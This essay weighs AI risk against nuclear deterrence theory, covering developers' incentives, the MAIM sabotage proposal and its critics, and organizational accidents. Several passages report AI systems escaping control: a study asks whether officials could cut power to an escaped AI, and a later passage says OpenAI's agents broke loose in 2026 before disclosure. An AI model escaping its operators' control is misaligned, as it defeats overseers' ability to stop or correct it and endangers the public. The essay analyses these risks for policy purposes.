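A government that starts a nuclear war may lose the whole country, while a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company worth 500 has a project that would earn 20 but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident costing other people 100,000. The expected harm to others is 1,000, fifty times the gain, but the shareholders' expected loss is 5, so the project looks profitable to them. Limited liability matters most for disasters after which the courts still function. If an accident would kill the shareholders too, their position is closer to that of a ruler who fears retaliation.

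Companies are also easier to control than states, because customers, employees and governments have more power over them than anyone has over, for example, Pakistan's army. Customers can leave, courts can award damages, and a government can fine a company or close it. Employees can quit and speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

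Governments are less ready to use their power than this suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if an AI escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even after the power was cut, backup generators might keep the system running, as they kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Congress could fix the legal problem, but it can't regulate a developer in China, and the Trump administration has cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason to regulate American companies less.

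### Safety methods can spread

An AI developer that finds a better way to control its systems can give it to everyone. In the example of ten developers, a method that halved each one's risk would cut the total from 18 percent to just under 10. That is about five times the reduction one developer could achieve by quitting.

Nuclear states have found this kind of help hard to give, as Pakistan and the American coded locks showed. AI developers, by contrast, can publish a safety method openly and test it for themselves. Rendall and his co-authors think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, although they expect a race to make cooperation harder. Sharing safety methods may also speed up the race, because a model that is easier to control is easier to sell. And if every developer relied on the same flawed method, they could all fail together.

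If humans lose control of an AI, it could do harm without any enemy carrying out a threat, and there would be nobody to bargain with. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that deterrence might not work on such an AI, because sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force would give it no reason to stop.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

One proposal would add the missing enemy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for mutual vulnerability. It would work roughly like this:

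1. A state watches its rivals' AI projects, mainly by spying.
2. It concludes that one of them is close to superintelligence. It expects the rival either to dominate everyone else or to lose control of the system, and it considers both intolerable.
3. It sabotages the project in secret. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centers or power plants.
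4. Each state foresees this and doesn't try to get there alone.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states would start behaving this way without any agreement. They want governments to make the result more stable by discussing which projects they would attack, building data centers far from cities, and developing ways to inspect them.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds that the plan falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, partly because sabotage leaves the victim little worse off than giving up would have. If a state values superintelligence at 100 and would lose 10 from a wrecked project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has a better than 91 percent chance of success. A 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation deters because retaliation would destroy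 so much more than the attacker hoped to gain. The threat of sabotage would deter more if it might lead to war, but the plan's supporters want to reduce that danger.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because protecting a project takes money and time away from research. They added that a state that protected its project heavily and refused all inspections would reveal its intentions. This second point is doubtful, because developers have ordinary reasons to protect their work from thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States deter the theft and sabotage of its AI by threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences. MAIM, by contrast, requires American projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. If that vulnerability also let thieves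 copy the leading models, more developers could join the race.

#### Can a state see how close its rival is?

American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust in paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's article, anything similar is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold describes the difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centers, but they may miss a better algorithm. Progress may come in sudden bursts and in many laboratories at once. Spying can also worsen the rivalry, partly because what a state learns about a rival's progress may help it catch up. Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power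 than they expected.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Imagine that a state watches twenty foreign projects, one of which is close to superintelligence, and judges each project correctly 90 percent of the time. On average it would raise 2.8 alarms, of which 1.9 would be false. If it attacked after every alarm, about two thirds of its attacks would hit projects that were not close to superintelligence.

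Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their plan. That is true, and the inspections they propose would help. But a government that has already prepared to sabotage its rivals can act on a false alarm faster than one that hasn't, so it matters a great deal whether the inspections or the threats come first.

#### Where is the line?

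A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an AI project can advance gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask at what point China should act if the United States progresses this way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the point when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, which they call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis fears that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

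Rendall and his co-authors may be right about the speed and still have trouble identifying when the line has been crossed. They think AI coding agents may already be starting such a process, with people still involved. If human involvement shrinks gradually, no single day will stand out as the time to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. This gives their argument some support, but other states may have left the grid alone for different reasons. A country also may not know when its own AI research has begun to frighten a rival, whereas it knows when it is attacking a power grid.

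#### Would sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of sabotage might itself be deterred. If the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China could decide that losing the AI race was the smaller risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects eventually became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

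Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race would invite conflict anyway, and that small acts of sabotage would give a rival time to reconsider before anyone fired a missile. They compare the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is less convincing now, because a second bombing campaign followed in 2026 and outsiders know less about Iran's program than they did before the attacks. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

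In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He got this figure by multiplying three probabilities. He thought it 70 percent likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent likely that China would then do enough damage to cause the delay, and 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can probably fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

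In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that rivals rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Others would rather make winning the race matter less. The political scientist James Fearon, in his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a nuclear state could take to protect its arsenal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War for a plan to make AI systems and the industry around them harder to disrupt. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or to attack first, much as a state with a second-strike capability has less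 reason to fire early. Preparing to survive a breakthrough seems a better use of the nuclear analogy than MAIM, though it offers no protection from an AI that escapes.

### Deterrence or accidents?

Waltz's argument requires leaders who can foresee the harm, know that their own actions would cause it, and lose little by waiting. Based on the table, AI developers seem to meet all three conditions poorly. They disagree about the harm, may suffer it because of somebody else's mistake, and lose money while they wait. Fear can still restrain a developer that considers the risk high enough, especially if it has few rivals. But the argument was persuasive for nuclear weapons because almost any sane ruler would reach the same conclusion, and that is not true of AI developers.

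Sagan's argument requires far fewer assumptions. It applies wherever organizations with ambitions and habits of their own handle something complicated and dangerous, even if their leaders all agree about the danger. In one respect it fits AI better than nuclear weapons. No developer wants to lose control of its AI, so any loss of control would almost certainly be an accident, whereas a nuclear war could begin with a deliberate order, which deterrence exists to prevent.

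Reports about OpenAI in 2026 describe slow disclosure and a weakened internal check, the kinds of failure that Sagan found in the American nuclear forces of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of this evidence comes from campaigners against superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that OpenAI's agents first broke loose in May, about two months before the company disclosed it. Outside investigators later found the episode worse than the first announcements had implied. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models were too dangerous. That report came out within two weeks of the company's admission that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model. OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere.

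Optimists can fairly reply that AI companies are better placed to learn than nuclear forces were. They can run a test thousands of times and withdraw a faulty model. Outsiders investigated the OpenAI break-ins within weeks, whereas historians waited decades for the records of American nuclear accidents. The Berkeley group found some of these habits in organizations that do dangerous work safely. But aircraft carrier crews developed their habits over many years with equipment that changed slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

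Accidents might even give companies a selfish reason to be careful. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI companies and countries. He argues that those best prepared for accidents could overtake rivals that reached advanced AI first, because those rivals would lose more of their gains to accidents and disruption. A company that believed this would treat safety as an investment and would lose less by restraint than the table suggests. The argument covers only accidents that a company can survive, because in any other accident a careful developer gains nothing from having prepared better than its rivals.
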